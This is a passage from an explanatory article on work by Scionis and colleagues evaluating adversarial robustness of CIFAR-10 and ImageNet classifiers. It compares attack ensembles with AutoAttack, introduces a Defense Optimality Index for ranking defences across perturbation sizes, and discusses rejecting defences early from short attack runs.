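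They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 other networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The table shows the number of networks on which each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. "Usual epsilon" means the perturbation limit evaluators normally use with AutoAttack, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity.

| Norm | Measure | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
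|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Whole curve | 8 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| l1 | Usual epsilon | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| l2 | Whole curve | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| l2 | Usual epsilon | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| l-infinity | Whole curve | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| l-infinity | Usual epsilon | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles are stronger under l2. With 12,000 passes, they lowered robust accuracy at the usual epsilon by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and by 4.8 points more on one ImageNet network. Under l-infinity, the norm that researchers use most, AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 points on average.

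The largest ensemble's advantage across whole l-infinity curves is also small. Its average index was 99.6%, compared with 99.2% for AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten epsilons and joining the results with straight lines, which could account for part of the gap.

The largest ensemble takes more passes per image than AutoAttack took on any of these networks at the usual epsilon, but it produces a curve across perturbation sizes instead of a score at one size. An evaluator who needs only the standard l-infinity score therefore has little reason to switch. The new ensembles look like the better choice for producing a curve or measuring l2 robustness.

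### How rankings change

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 30 networks at a range of perturbation sizes (epsilons). As epsilon changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking under l2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places under l-infinity.

The choice of epsilon can change which of two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust. At the usual l2 epsilon of 0.5, a network by Wang and colleagues has 70.3% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues has 58.9%, but at larger epsilons the second network has the higher robust accuracy. The number of places a network moves in the ranking can exaggerate such differences, since a few images can make networks with nearly equal scores swap places.

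To rank defences without choosing one epsilon, the researchers define a defence frontier. For each image, the frontier uses the largest distance that the attacks found for any network. A network's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. Under l2, Maini and colleagues' network has a DOI of 60.4% and Wang and colleagues' has 59.5%, although Wang and colleagues' network ranks higher at an epsilon of 0.5.

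The index also shows that robustness under one norm does not reliably predict robustness under another. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues has the highest l-infinity index, at 87.7%, but ranks 16th of 20 under l2. The single ranking at 8/255 would not show this difference, and would also put the network about a point behind two others under l-infinity.

Users of the DOI still have to decide which epsilons matter, because it gives equal weight to every epsilon up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero. That range can include changes large enough that a person would give a different answer, where robustness may be impossible or undesirable. A network can also gain area at large epsilons while losing it at small ones, where people rarely notice the changes. Scionis and colleagues accept that an average doesn't show where a network is robust, and advise users to look at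 the part of the curve that matters for their application.

### Rejecting a defence early

A short run can be enough to reject a defence, because further passes can only find closer adversarial examples, which may lower the estimated robust accuracy curve but never raise it. If a developer claims 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 and a run of 4,000 passes leaves 45% on the same images, the claim is false however long the run continues.

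Scionis and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare two networks under l-infinity. After 4,000 passes, the curve of Maini and colleagues' network was already below the 12,000-pass curve of Gowal and colleagues' network at every epsilon. An evaluator could reject Maini and colleagues' network as an improvement at that point and skip the remaining 8,000 passes. This shows that the network would score lower under the full test, but not that it is truly less robust, because a stronger attack might lower the curve of Gowal and colleagues' network too.

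A high curve after a short attack doesn't show that a model is robust, because a longer attack may lower the curve sharply, as it did for the vision transformer that Huang and colleagues tested.

Even 12,000 passes can't prove that a defence is robust. Unlike AutoAttack, these ensembles use only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles can't faithfully test defences that mask their gradients or contain components with no usable derivative. They suggest adding black-box attacks, which the method allows because it needs only the distance that each attack finds.
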